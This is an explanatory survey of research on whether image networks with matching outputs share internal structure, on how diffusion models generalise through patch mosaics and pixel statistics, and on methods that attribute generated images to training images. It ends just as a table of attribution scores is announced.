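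The match is very close but not perfect, and it covers only 65,536 pixel positions. An observer who could ask for colours between the pixels, or measure tiny errors, might be able to tell the networks apart, but would still not learn which one has a neuron for the mouth. In *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, a theoretical paper without experiments, Thomas (2025) argues more generally that different internal mechanisms may agree on every result when people can intervene only on observable variables. Changing a prompt is an intervention of this kind.

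### An exact case with two hidden neurons

In a linear network, the outputs can match exactly. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed networks in which a matrix W₁ turns the input into hidden activity and a second matrix W₂ turns the hidden activity into the output. For any invertible matrix G,

W₂W₁ = (W₂G⁻¹)(GW₁),

because G⁻¹ and G cancel. The network on the right has different weights and different hidden activity, but gives the same output for every input.

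Suppose that such a network sets the brightness of a skull's two eyes. It receives two numbers, p and q, and should make the left eye p + q and the right eye p − q. In network A, the first layer passes p and q along unchanged and the second does the arithmetic:

W₁ = [1 0; 0 1], W₂ = [1 1; 1 −1],

where a semicolon separates the rows. Now let G = [1 1; 1 −1]. This gives network B:

GW₁ = [1 1; 1 −1], W₂G⁻¹ = [1 0; 0 1].

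Network B does the arithmetic in the first layer and copies the results in the second. For p = 5 and q = 1, the two networks compare as follows.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden activity | 5, 1 | 6, 4 |
| Brightness of left and right eye | 6, 4 | 6, 4 |
| Brightness after raising the weight from p to the first hidden neuron from 1 to 1.2 | 7, 5 | 7, 4 |

Networks A and B produce the same image for every p and q. But A has one neuron for the eyes' shared brightness, while B has a separate neuron for each eye. Slightly changing one weight therefore brightens both eyes in A but only the left eye in B.

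Braun and colleagues gave a linear network the task of placing items in a hierarchy, and chose its weights so that the hidden activities for the items, plotted as points, formed the shape of an elephant. The network still solved the task. They also reshaped the hidden activity of a nonlinear network that classifies handwritten digits, so that its activity on 1,024 images resembled two elephants. The network gave every training image the same label as before, though its exact outputs may have changed. Other changes to nonlinear networks preserve the outputs exactly, such as duplicating a hidden neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies.

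### Is the skull network really disorganised?

Networks A and B also give a reason to doubt the skull experiment. The matrix G is a mirror reflection combined with a stretch by √2, so apart from scale, the two networks hold the same hidden information along different axes. Yet changing a single weight makes A look unified and B look fractured. The gradient-trained skull network might also be well organised, but along directions that don't line up with its neurons.

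Kumar and colleagues tested this possibility in two ways. First, they redrew the hidden activity along its principal components, the directions in which it varies most. The patterns became slightly more orderly but remained far less orderly than those of the Picbreeder network. Second, they moved a random column of weights in a random direction instead of changing a single weight. This treats all rotations of the axes alike. In the eyes example, it would produce the same mixture of changes in A and B, apart from scale. The two networks still differed, with the Picbreeder skull changing in meaningful ways and keeping its symmetry while the other skull became distorted. So the gradient-trained network is probably not a rotated copy of the Picbreeder one, although it could have a more complicated kind of order that stretches or bends the axes.

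The paper prints only some of the weight changes, so readers might also suspect that the researchers picked the most flattering examples. Kumar and colleagues write that they tried to show both networks at their best while choosing examples typical of the majority. They also published the complete set, which addresses the concern about selection, but someone still had to judge whether a change to a skull was "meaningful".

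Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) automated that judgement in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*. Working separately from the original team, they changed each non-zero weight, one at a time, and asked a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, whether the result still showed a skull. A network's score is the share of its weights that pass this test. Gradient-trained networks thinned out with three standard pruning methods scored 0 on the skull, the butterfly and the apple. Their own method removes one of each pair of neurons with nearly the same pattern, then retrains what is left. It cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343, and many of the remaining neurons had clear left-right symmetry. Networks pruned this way scored above 0 on all three pictures, and the number of layers that gave the best score differed from picture to picture.

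A weight that hardly affects the picture also passes the test, so a high score may partly reflect a network's tolerance of small changes, however the network is organised. The results still support the original finding that gradient descent tends to produce a fractured internal structure here. Do and colleagues also found that the wiring matters. When they kept the wiring of a Picbreeder network in its layered form and retrained the other weights, some neurons became symmetrical again.

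Another objection is that Picbreeder networks mix sine waves, bell curves and other functions within a single layer, which is unusual in modern AI. Kumar and colleagues therefore trained networks made only of ReLUs, which are much more common. In the skull network, neurons showed recognisable skull shapes overlaid with erratic fine patterns, which cancelled out in the final image. The butterfly and apple networks also remained disorganised.

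### Different histories, different insides

Gradient descent doesn't have to produce a fractured network. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, a paper from November that shares two authors with the original study, repeated the butterfly experiment and again got irregular neurons. They then trained the network with a second goal. A small, separate autoencoder tries to compress the pattern of each neuron to two numbers and rebuild it. The main network minimises

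pixel error + λ × rebuilding error,

where λ sets how much the second term counts. A symmetrical or repetitive pattern is easier to rebuild from two numbers than a jumble, so the second term rewards regular neurons.

In the successful runs, many neurons were simple and symmetrical. A variant that compressed whole layers produced neurons that emphasised the butterfly's main shape. The method didn't work every time, and the results depended partly on the random starting weights. The successful networks also drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. Still, even an outsider who knew that gradient descent had produced the butterfly would not know whether its network was fractured.

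Evolution alone is also not enough to produce a well-organised network. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which the same evolutionary algorithm was given Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets, without people choosing along the way. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals, a possible sign of fracture. This suggests that aiming directly at a picture may matter more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent.

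*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) reran Picbreeder with AI models in place of human users. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite choosing the parents, the system bred a cruder skull. The network behind it was much less fractured than the gradient-trained one, but none of its weights neatly opened the mouth or closed an eye when changed. The two networks draw different skulls, so this comparison is looser than one between networks with matching outputs.

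It is less clear how far this applies to large models. Kumar and colleagues offer the skull as an analogy for a large model's whole range of behaviour, and look for signs of fracture in such models. One of their examples is an image generator, the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in March 2025. They asked it for an ape holding up a hand with an extra thumb. All three pictures were wrong, each in a different way. One ape had three fingers and two extra thumbs. When they replaced "ape" with "man", the generator succeeded every time. They infer that it has separate procedures for adding a thumb to a human hand and to an ape's.

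This is weak evidence about the generator's internal structure. The generator may have a single procedure for extra thumbs but be bad at drawing ape hands, which would produce much the same failures. Three pictures per prompt is also a very small sample. The example does establish that the generator's outputs are uneven between apes and men. A later model that draws both hands correctly might have a single procedure or two good ones. Kumar and colleagues make the same point about language models. GPT-3 miscounted animals but counted stationery correctly, and GPT-4 gets both right, but the improvement alone doesn't show that GPT-4 has one procedure for counting.

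Evidence from large language models is mixed. Sheppard and colleagues cite studies that found orderly geometric structures for counting, colours and the days of the week, but also one in which GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3 percent less well after changes to the prompt that didn't affect its meaning. They suggest that models may organise well-covered topics better than rare ones. If so, more data might repair a fractured network, which Kumar and colleagues also consider possible. However, when Do and colleagues trained one network to draw three different pictures in a small test, the neurons lost the clear meanings they had in networks that drew only one. Training on three unrelated pictures is a poor test of training on millions of related ones, so the question remains open.

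### When the task does constrain the inside

Training is biased toward some of the networks that produce the right outputs, and some biases narrow the possibilities considerably. Braun and colleagues showed that if a linear network solves its task with the smallest possible sum of squared weights, ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖², its hidden activity is unique apart from a rotation or reflection. The training data therefore completely determine how similar the hidden activities for any two inputs are.

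Two networks that produce the same images can both have the smallest possible sum of squared weights and still have neurons that represent different things. In the eyes example, the sum is 6 for both A and B, and the smallest possible sum is 4√2, or about 5.7. An engineer can reach that minimum from either network by rescaling the hidden neurons and adjusting the second layer to compensate. One of the resulting networks has a neuron for the brightness the eyes share, and the other has a neuron for each eye. The similarities between inputs are the same in both.

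Braun and colleagues also asked what might favour these constrained solutions. Good performance on new data doesn't, and neither does resistance to noisy inputs. If someone adds random noise of variance σ² to every input number, the average error grows by

(σ²/2) × ‖W₂W₁‖²,

which depends only on the product of the matrices, so it is the same for A and B. Noise in the weights has a different effect. With the noise scaled suitably for each layer, the average extra error depends on

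‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²,

where X contains all the training inputs. The first term measures the size of the hidden activity and the second the size of the output weights, and both can differ between networks that compute the same thing.

For example, suppose an engineer multiplies the activity of network A's first hidden neuron by 10 and divides its outgoing weights by 10. The outputs stay the same, but when p = 5, the neuron's activity is now 50 instead of 5. An error of 0.1 in its weight to the left eye therefore changes that eye's brightness by 5 instead of 0.5. An error of 0.1 in p has the same effect as before.

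If a network withstands noise in its weights as well as possible, the training data determine the similarities among its hidden activity patterns. Braun and colleagues found a similar pattern in nonlinear digit classifiers. They enlarged trained networks with rescaled, duplicated or useless neurons without changing any output. When the researchers added noise to the weights, the enlarged networks lost accuracy faster than the originals. Networks with duplicated neurons lost less accuracy than the other enlarged networks, because noise partly averages out across the copies.

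An outsider can add noise to an input, such as an uploaded picture, but in the linear case this doesn't reveal how the network divides its computation between layers. To reveal that, the noise has to be added to the weights. An outsider who knew that training had strongly favoured small weights could perhaps infer which inputs the network represents similarly, although the exact result covers only two-layer linear networks. Small weights also don't guarantee a unified representation, as the two versions of the eyes network show.

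### Separately trained diffusion models that agree

Kumar and colleagues trained a network to copy another network's picture, but diffusion models can produce matching pictures without being trained to copy each other. In *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained different models on the same data, then gave them the same starting noise and used a deterministic sampler, which adds no further randomness. The models produced nearly identical pictures, even when they differed in architecture and training procedure.

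To measure the agreement, the researchers started both models in each pair from the same 10,000 samples of noise. They counted two pictures as a match if a program for detecting copied images scored their similarity above 0.6, where 1 is the maximum and 0.4 already means a strong visual resemblance. They also compared each generated picture with the training images to check whether it was new.

In experiments on the CIFAR-10 photographs, when the training set was small for the size of the network, the models agreed because they had memorised the same photographs and were reproducing them. This agreement weakened with more data but returned once there was enough, and the models then agreed on pictures that were not in the training set. Zhang and colleagues found no comparable agreement among generative adversarial networks or variational autoencoders, two older kinds of image generator.

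The sampling procedure helps explain the result. With a deterministic sampler, the score function alone determines which picture a given piece of noise becomes, so two networks that have learned nearly the same score function will usually turn the same noise into nearly the same picture. In the small-data case, the ideal score function depends only on the training images, and Zhang and colleagues confirmed that large networks come close to it. They argue that in the large-data case, all the models are learning the score function of the wider population of images from which the training set came.

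Zahra Kadkhodaie and colleagues found strong support for that explanation by training two networks on parts of a data set that had no images in common. Once each part was large enough, the networks learned nearly the same score function and turned the same noise into nearly the same picture. They could not both have memorised that picture, because they had no training images in common. This also matters for training influence, because if a network trained on entirely different photographs produces almost the same picture, no single photograph in either set was indispensable to it. The picture depends on what the two sets share.

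The networks agree on which picture each piece of starting noise becomes, as well as on how often each kind of picture appears. A generator that rotated its starting noise would still produce the same kinds of pictures equally often, but it would turn each piece of noise into a different picture. Standard diffusion training apparently produces one particular mapping from noise to pictures. Someone who knows how a model was trained and has similar data might therefore learn a good deal about what it will draw by training a second model. Checking the match directly requires giving both models the same noise, which users of commercial services generally can't do.

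This does not extend to the inside of the network. The models that Zhang and colleagues compared included a U-ViT, which is built from transformer layers, and models with a more traditional convolutional design. Their parts don't correspond one to one, so they compute nearly the same function with different machinery. They might still encode depth or symmetry in similar ways, since training on the same task could favour similar solutions, but matching pictures are not enough to confirm this. Even complete agreement on the score function, at every noise level and for every noisy image, would leave some of the freedom that Braun and colleagues describe. For example, an engineer could duplicate a neuron in one of the denoising network's feed-forward layers and halve the outgoing weights of both copies without changing the pictures the model produces.

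## Predicting a model's images from its training data and architecture

If separately trained diffusion models turn the same noise into nearly the same picture, it might be possible to calculate that picture without training a model. Kamb and Ganguli (2025) did this for small networks in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*. They calculated individual pictures from the training images, the starting noise and some facts about the network, and the results closely matched the trained networks' outputs.

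### Why a perfect model could only copy

The training task has an exact best solution. Let y₁, …, y_N be the training images and x a noisy picture, with a as the picture's share in the noising formula. The ideal score function is then

s(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) × (√a yᵢ − x) / (1 − a),

wᵢ(x) = exp(−‖x − √a yᵢ‖² / 2(1 − a)) / Σⱼ exp(−‖x − √a yⱼ‖² / 2(1 − a)).

Each term pulls the noisy picture x toward one training image scaled down by √a. The weight wᵢ is the probability that x is a noisy version of image i, so the weights add up to 1. As x moves toward an image, that image's weight rises and its pull strengthens. One image soon has nearly all the weight, and the process ends on an exact copy of it.

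A model that learned the ideal score perfectly could only reproduce its training set. Given enough training data, real models produce new images instead, so the score they learn must differ from the ideal one in some useful way.

### From whole images to patches

Kamb and Ganguli looked for the cause in convolutional networks, whose layers apply the same small filter at every position. This limits the networks in two ways. Each output pixel depends only on a patch of the input around it (locality), and shifting the input shifts the output (equivariance). Kamb and Ganguli then worked out the best possible approximation to the ideal score under these limitations.

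With equivariance alone, the formula stays the same except that the sum also includes every shifted copy of every training image. The result is still a training image, possibly moved sideways. With locality alone, each pixel has its own set of weights, which depend only on how well the patch around it matches the patches at the same position in the training images. Distant pixels can then move toward different training images. With both limitations, the matching patch can come from anywhere in any training image. The score at pixel p becomes

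s(x, p) = Σᵤ wᵤ(x, p) × (√a u₀ − x_p) / (1 − a),

where u runs over all training patches, u₀ is the centre pixel of u, and the weight wᵤ depends on the distance between √a u and the patch of x around p.

A strip of six pixels is enough to show the effect. Let 0 be dark and 1 be light, and suppose there are two training images, each with one light dot:

A = (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), B = (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0).

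Partway through denoising, at a = 0.81, the noisy strip is (0.1, 0.8, 0, 0.1, 0.7, 0). The ideal score weights A at 0.62 and B at 0.38. A's lead grows as the noise falls, and the process ends with A.

Now each pixel's rule uses only that pixel and its two neighbours. At pixel 2, the patch from A has a dot in the centre and gets a weight of 0.84, while the patch from B is dark. At pixel 5, the patch with the dot comes from B and gets a weight of 0.77. The rule doesn't require both pixels to follow the same training image, so both become light and the finished strip has two dots.

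Equivariance adds patches from other positions. If the ends of the strip join up in a ring, the two training images contain twelve patches of four kinds, with these total weights at pixel 5:

| Patch | Number in the training images | Total weight at pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|
| dark, light, dark | 2 | 49.7% |
| dark, dark, dark | 6 | 45.6% |
| light, dark, dark | 2 | 2.9% |
| dark, dark, light | 2 | 1.8% |

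The dot has only slightly more weight because dark patches are so common. One more denoising step, to a = 0.96, raises the dot's weight to 84 percent. With different noise, a dot could have appeared at pixel 3 or 4, where neither training image has one.

Kamb and Ganguli proved that when the process settles, every pixel of the finished picture equals the centre pixel of the training patch that best matches its surroundings. They call this picture a locally consistent patch mosaic. If the training set consists of one all-black and one all-white image and the patches measure 3 × 3 pixels, a mosaic can be any black-and-white pattern in which each pixel has the majority colour of its own patch, so two training images allow a vast number of new ones. The patch weights also offer a way to credit training images for a result. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Du and colleagues,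 2025) uses this approach to compute attribution scores.

### How well the predictions matched

Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory on two kinds of convolutional network. Their ResNet, a short stack of layers, could use at most a 17 × 17 pixel window of the input for each output pixel. Their U-Net also processed smaller versions of the picture, so its window could cover the whole image. They trained both on handwritten digits (MNIST), items of clothing (FashionMNIST), small photographs of varied subjects (CIFAR-10), and celebrity faces (CelebA). For each combination of network and dataset, they gave the network and the theory's formula the same 100 samples of noise and compared the resulting pictures pixel by pixel. The table gives the median r², where 1 means perfect agreement. The scores in brackets are for the ideal formula, which memorises the training images.

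| Training images | ResNet | U-Net |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.94 (0.61) | 0.89 (0.70) |
| FashionMNIST | 0.94 (0.68) | 0.93 (0.80) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 (0.42) | 0.90 (0.41) |
| CelebA | 0.96 (0.47) | 0.90 (0.55) |

The figure for the U-Net on CelebA comes from the version with locality alone, which did better there than the version with both limitations (0.85). Eyes and mouths are in much the same place in every CelebA photograph, and a network whose window covers the whole picture can use the edges to determine each pixel's position.

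The theory also reproduced the networks' mistakes. The networks trained on clothing sometimes drew trousers with three legs or tops with three sleeves, and the formula, given the same noise, often did too. As with the two dots, this happens because the patches late in the process are less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture can turn into a sleeve regardless of how many sleeves there already are.

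Many diffusion models also have self-attention layers, which let every part of the picture influence every other part and so break the locality assumption. On a publicly available U-Net with self-attention, trained on CIFAR-10, the theory's median r² fell to about 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the memorising formula. Some of this network's pictures were incoherent and looked much like the predicted mosaic, while others were coherent and looked little like it. In the largest group, the network seemed to have turned part of the mosaic into a recognisable object, often by smoothing the background around it. The theory doesn't explain how attention produces these objects.

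### What had to be known in advance

Kamb and Ganguli derived a rule from two general properties of the architecture, without examining the weights, and it predicted the pictures that networks produced from new noise. The rule also passed a test on a modified network, a ResNet trained on MNIST with opposite edges of the picture joined, which removes the information that edges give about position. Both the rule and the network then produced fewer recognisable digits and more texture. The rule's median r² was lower in this test, at 0.77, but the memorising formula's was only 0.15.

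This is good evidence about what the networks compute. It is also evidence about training influence, because the formula traces each pixel to particular training patches. It is much weaker evidence about internal representations, because a ResNet contains no list of training patches to search and must compute something close to the formula in another way.

The method also needs much more than generated images, and the user of a commercial image service has none of this extra information. The researchers had the complete training set, the exact starting noise, the noise schedule and the architecture. They also needed the patch size at each step, which the theory doesn't supply, so they fed noisy pictures to the trained network and chose the patch size that best matched its predictions. In a later replication on CIFAR-10, the best patch width fell from the full 32 pixels to 3 over ten steps.

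### Does locality come from the network or the pictures?

*Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) accepts that trained models are local but disputes the cause. It argues that a denoiser relies on nearby pixels because nearby pixels in photographs tend to have similar values, and the network learns this from the data.

Their argument starts from the Wiener filter, the best denoiser that uses only weighted sums of pixels. It splits a picture into principal components, the independent patterns of variation in the training data, and multiplies each by

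λ / (λ + σ²),

where λ is the variance of the component in the data and σ² is the variance of the noise. The filter keeps strong patterns and suppresses those that the noise has drowned out.

Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. With a noise variance σ² of 1, the best estimate of the first pixel is 0.37 times its own noisy value plus 0.28 times its neighbour's. With σ² = 0.01, the weights are 0.95 and 0.04. If the pixels are uncorrelated, the neighbour's weight is zero at any noise level. The patch of pixels that affects the estimate therefore shrinks as the noise falls, as Kamb and Ganguli observed, and this calculation involves no convolutional network.

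The two accounts predict similar behaviour on ordinary photographs, so telling them apart requires changing the architecture and the data separately. Lukoianov and colleagues did both, starting with the architecture. They trained a U-Net and a diffusion transformer, which uses attention instead of convolution, on CIFAR-10. They then measured each network's sensitivity field, the map of how strongly each input pixel affects a given output pixel. The two fields were similar to each other and to that of the Wiener filter.

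They then kept the U-Net but changed the training images, adding a large letter W to every CIFAR-10 image, always in the same place but in a random colour. In one version of the experiment, the W was faint. All the pixels within the W now varied together, however far apart they were, and U-Nets trained on these images developed W-shaped sensitivity fields. Kamb and Ganguli's theory, which assumes square patches, would not have predicted this. Real data can have a similar effect. On a dataset of centred faces, the output near one eye depended partly on distant parts of the face.

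The W experiment shows that the data can determine the shape of the sensitivity field when the network is flexible enough. A U-Net is flexible enough because its window can cover the whole picture. A ResNet with a 17-pixel window could not use the far side of a W on a 32-pixel image in a single step, whatever the correlations. Kamb and Ganguli's results also show that architecture matters when the data stay the same. Their U-Net drew more structured faces than a ResNet trained on the same images, and joining the edges of the picture changed the digits. The architecture seems to limit which pixels a network can use, while the data determine which of those it learns to use. Training both kinds of network on the W images would test this directly. Lukoianov and colleagues accept that architecture affects the quality of the pictures, though they see its main role as capturing patterns already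 in the data.

### What the agreement scores can settle

Lukoianov and colleagues also built their own predictor. It keeps the patch formula without the shifted copies, and replaces the square patches with shapes taken from the Wiener filter. Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026), in *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, later showed that this predictor, Kamb and Ganguli's and an earlier one of their own are all variants of a single formula, and compared them on a different network. These are the average r² scores from the two comparisons on CIFAR-10:

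| Predictor | Lukoianov and colleagues | Niedoba and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal score (memorising) | −0.55 | −0.14 |
| Kamb and Ganguli | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Lukoianov and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Wiener filter | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Niedoba and colleagues, best version | – | 0.76 |
| A second trained network | 0.85 | 0.93 |

These numbers are not comparable with Kamb and Ganguli's. The later papers report r² values below zero, which are impossible for a squared correlation, so they must be using a stricter measure that also penalises an image with the right pattern but the wrong contrast. The networks and the number of denoising steps also differ.

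The ranking also differs between papers. On photographs of animal faces, Lukoianov and colleagues reported a score of 0.76 for their own predictor and 0.60 for the Wiener filter. Niedoba and colleagues, who reimplemented every method, got 0.38 and 0.68, respectively. Some of the difference may come from the threshold below which Lukoianov and colleagues' method ignores a pixel, which still has to be chosen. In their own tests on CIFAR-10, the score ranged from 0.40 to 0.77 depending on this threshold, and the best threshold for photographs worked poorly for digits.

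The Wiener filter's score is a problem for anyone hoping to infer a mechanism from pictures. The filter doesn't match patches or copy anything from individual training images, yet it predicts the pictures about as well as theories that do. A fairly high r² may mean only that a theory puts the broad areas of light and colour in the right places. To choose between theories, researchers need cases where the predictions differ, such as the W images or the three-legged trousers.

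The best formula also falls well short of a second trained network, 0.76 against 0.93, so the two networks share something that none of the formulas captures. Niedoba and colleagues say their predicted pictures have the right overall structure but lack coherence. They reached 0.76 only by tuning the formula to imitate one network's denoising and adding pictures generated by a diffusion model to the training patches, so the result is not a prediction from the training data and architecture alone. The tests covered only small pictures, most with a single subject.

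Attention is one obvious candidate for the missing part. *How Do DiTs Denoise?* (October 2026) connects the patch formulas to trained diffusion transformers and tests when their attention layers pick out useful parts of the image. This requires access to the networks' internals, which the patch theory did not need.

### How far this reaches generators that take text

Kamb and Ganguli's CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST models received a class label, such as "cat" or "shirt", and so did the formula. The theory handles labels easily, because the formula can average only the training images with that label, and CIFAR-10 has 5,000 for each. But a long caption may belong to just one training image, and most prompts belong to none. Applied literally, the formula would return that one image in the first case and have nothing to average in the second. A text-conditioned model has to generalise from its training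 captions to new ones, and neither patches nor correlations between pixels explain how it does so.

Text also has no position in the picture. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) describes a patch-based network whose instructions are marks on a grid that show where things should go. The researchers could divide the grid along with the picture and give each patch only the marks inside it. A prompt such as "a doctor at a desk" cannot be divided this way, and cross-attention makes the whole prompt available to every part of the picture.

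The linear account may also apply, to a limited extent, to models such as Stable Diffusion, which takes text prompts. According to the Kempner Institute's *The Hidden Linear Structure in Diffusion Models*, it explains why the path from noise to picture in these models stays close to a flat surface of few dimensions, often only two. This explanation covers only the general shape of the path, so it doesn't predict whether a picture of a doctor will show a man.

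Slow computation is a further obstacle, since the patch formulas search the training set at every denoising step. Lukoianov and colleagues found that Kamb and Ganguli's method took 78 times as long as the trained network on CIFAR-10, which has only 50,000 tiny training images. *Fast and Scalable Analytical Diffusion* (2026) is about making the calculation faster.

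## Tracing a generated image to the training images behind it

Kamb and Ganguli traced each pixel of a generated image to particular training patches, but their formula works well only for small networks. Many other methods of data attribution assign each training image a share of responsibility for a generated one. They usually return a ranked list of training images, and those at the top often look like convincing sources, but showing that the model would have produced a different image without them is much harder.

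### Resemblance and influence

Suppose a generator draws a woman in a red hat, and its training set contains a photograph of a woman in a very similar hat. That photograph may have shaped the generated image. But if the training set also contains 300 other photographs of women in hats, the generator might have drawn the same woman without that one.

Dai and Gifford (2024), in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, distinguish visual analysis, which means looking for training images that resemble the generated one, from counterfactual analysis, which means working out what the model would have generated without a given training image. Only counterfactual analysis measures training influence. The direct way to do it is to train a second model from scratch without the image, give it the same starting noise and compare the two pictures.

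Testing an image's influence by retraining the model without it takes a full training run for every suspected image, and the effect of one image is usually small. In *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) retrained diffusion models after discarding a random 40 percent of the training images. The new models produced images strikingly similar to those of the original models from the same seeds. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) reports leaving single examples out of the training data of a small network that makes predictions about concrete. The predictions shifted, but distinguishing the shift from random variation between runs took a very large number of training runs.

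### Scoring an attribution method

Because removing a single image has such a small effect, researchers usually test attribution methods by removing many at once. A common test is the linear datamodeling score, which Zhao and colleagues compute by drawing 64 random halves of the training set and training three models on each half. They then add noise to the generated image and measure how well each group of models removes it. The attribution method's prediction of this result for each half is the sum of the scores it gave to the training images in that half. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predictions and the measurements, which is 1 if both put the halves in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated.

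For example, take a training set of four images, A to D. Method 1 gives them scores of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and method 2 gives them 3, 5, 0 and 1. In the table, "fit" is an invented measure that rises as the models get better at removing the noise.

| Images kept | Measured fit | Method 1 predicts | Method 2 predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 90 | 8 | 8 |
| A, C | 70 | 6 | 3 |
| A, D | 75 | 5 | 4 |
| B, C | 60 | 4 | 5 |
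| B, D | 40 | 3 | 6 |
| C, D | 55 | 1 | 1 |

If d is the difference between a half's predicted rank and its measured rank, the correlation for n halves is

1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Method 1 gets only two neighbouring pairs in the wrong order, so Σd² is 4 and its score is 0.89. Method 2 overrates image B. Its Σd² is 26 and its score is 0.26.

Adding up scores assumes that each image contributes separately. This fails if the training set contains two copies of a photograph and either would have been enough. The test also measures denoising error instead of changes in the picture itself. Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* that this error can change without changing what the model generates. Several groups therefore also remove the top-ranked images, retrain the model and regenerate the picture from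 the same noise.

### A model that can forget one image

Dai and Gifford found a way to remove one image's influence completely without retraining. They replaced the single diffusion model with an ensemble of models and averaged their noise predictions at each denoising step. Each model was trained on a different but overlapping part of the training set, so the researchers can remove an image's influence by switching off every model trained on it.

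They decide which member sees which image by giving each image a code of 0s and 1s. A 1 in the third position means that the third model trains on the image. All codes have the same number of 1s. With four models and two 1s per code, there are six possible codes:

1100, 1010, 1001, 0110, 0101, 0011.

To remove the image with code 1100, the researchers switch off models 1 and 2. Models 3 and 4 were not trained on that image, but each of the other five images was used to train at least one of them. Any image can be removed this way without losing the others, because two different codes with the same number of 1s each have a 1 somewhere the other has a 0. The number of codes grows very quickly with the number of models. An ensemble of 22 models, the size used for most of the experiments, has 705,432 codes with eleven 1s.

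Switching off models can also change how much weight the remaining images have. In the example, the image with code 0011 was in half of the original training sets but is in both of the remaining ones, so it now has more weight. *Training Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (Dai and Gifford, 2023), an earlier version of the work, proves that avoiding this imbalance would take at least roughly as many models as training images. The paper also reports a test with seven kinds of handwritten digit and seven models. Removing all the training images of the digit in a generated picture changed the digit 93 percent of the time, while removing those of a different digit changed it 43 percent of the time. Some of that 43 percent may be real influence, but some may come from cutting the ensemble from seven models to four.

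The 2024 paper compares the method with retraining. Dai and Gifford trained ensembles of 16 models on sets of 384 small images of digits and clothing. They also trained one ordinary model on the full set and 384 more that each lacked one image. They kept the initial weights and training order the same and replaced the missing image with a black square. For each of 1,024 generated pictures, they listed the eight training images most similar to it pixel by pixel and the eight whose removal changed it most.

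The eight closest look-alikes and the eight most influential images had at least one image in common for 272 pictures when the researchers used the ensemble, and for 283 when they used retraining. They would have expected 159 by chance, with a standard deviation of 12. So the two approaches gave similar results, and resemblance is somewhat related to influence. But for nearly three-quarters of the pictures, the two lists had no images in common.

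A faster approximation of the ensemble method produced an overlap for 838 of the 1,024 pictures. Judging methods by how similar the top-ranked images looked would have favored this approximation, even though it matched actual retraining much less closely. Dai and Gifford warn against treating visual similarity as the correct answer.

### Pictures that no single image explains

With the ensemble method, Dai and Gifford could generate every counterfactual for a picture, one for each training image or other source. Their term "counterfactual radius" means the distance from the picture to the counterfactual that differs most from it. If the radius is small, removing any one source would have changed the picture little.

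Across 23 ensembles, trained on between 256 and 162,770 images of digits, clothing, everyday objects, faces or art, the average radius fell as the training set grew. Extending the trend to 100 million images gives a radius too small for people to notice. However, this extrapolates far beyond the data, and the larger training sets also contained different kinds of images from the smaller ones. Resemblance also became a poorer guide to which training images affected the output. With 8,192 digits, some training images looked almost exactly like a generated digit, yet removing them made no visible difference to it.

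In a test on digits made only of black and white pixels, Dai and Gifford randomly sorted 59,984 training images into 190 groups of about 316 each. For 14 of 3,731 generated digits, removing any one group left every pixel the same. They call such pictures unattributable. The side effects of switching off models can't explain this result, since they would be expected to change the picture.

However, Dai and Gifford removed only one source at a time, though in some experiments a source was all the works of one artist or all the photographs of one celebrity. Removing a random group of 316 digits also leaves most of the similar digits in the training set. A generated 7 that stays the same when any one group is removed might still change if every slanted 7 were removed.

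Dai and Gifford suggest that unattributable pictures might fall outside existing copyright standards, because the model did not need access to any particular work to make them. But suppose a training set contains fifty copies of one photograph and the model reproduces it perfectly. Removing any single copy would probably change nothing, so the picture would count as unattributable unless someone had first grouped the copies.

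Removing a well-chosen group of training images does change the generated picture. In *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025) tested 110 pictures generated by a model trained on about 100,000 captioned photographs. For each picture, they removed 4,000 training images, retrained the model, regenerated the picture and measured its similarity to the original with CLIP, a network that compares the content of images and text. After random removals the average similarity was 0.79, and the gap below 1 was mostly due to variation between training runs. The average fell to 0.63 when they removed the images that looked most similar according to DINO, a network trained to recognise visual content, and to 0.58 with their best attribution method. Resemblance is therefore a fairly good guide to the influence of a large group, but of little use for single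 images.

### Attribution without the model

Zhao and colleagues' method, Nonparametric Diffusion Attribution, needs only the generated image and the training set. It adds noise to the generated image, uses the patch formula to find the training patches that match each part of it, and adds up the weights for each training image. It repeats this at half resolution to pick up larger shapes.

Most competing methods use the model's gradients. The gradient for an image is the change in the weights that would most quickly raise or lower the model's error on it. If a training image and a generated image have similar gradients, training on the first should also have improved the model's performance on the second. In its basic form, the score is

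influence ≈ g · H⁻¹ g′,

where g is the gradient for the generated image, g′ is the gradient for the training image, and H⁻¹ corrects for the fact that some directions are easier to move in than others. H has a row and a column for every weight, so practical methods such as TRAK and D-TRAK work with compressed gradients.

These are the linear datamodeling scores for generated images, multiplied by 100. CIFAR-2 is a set of 5,000 images taken from CIFAR-10.

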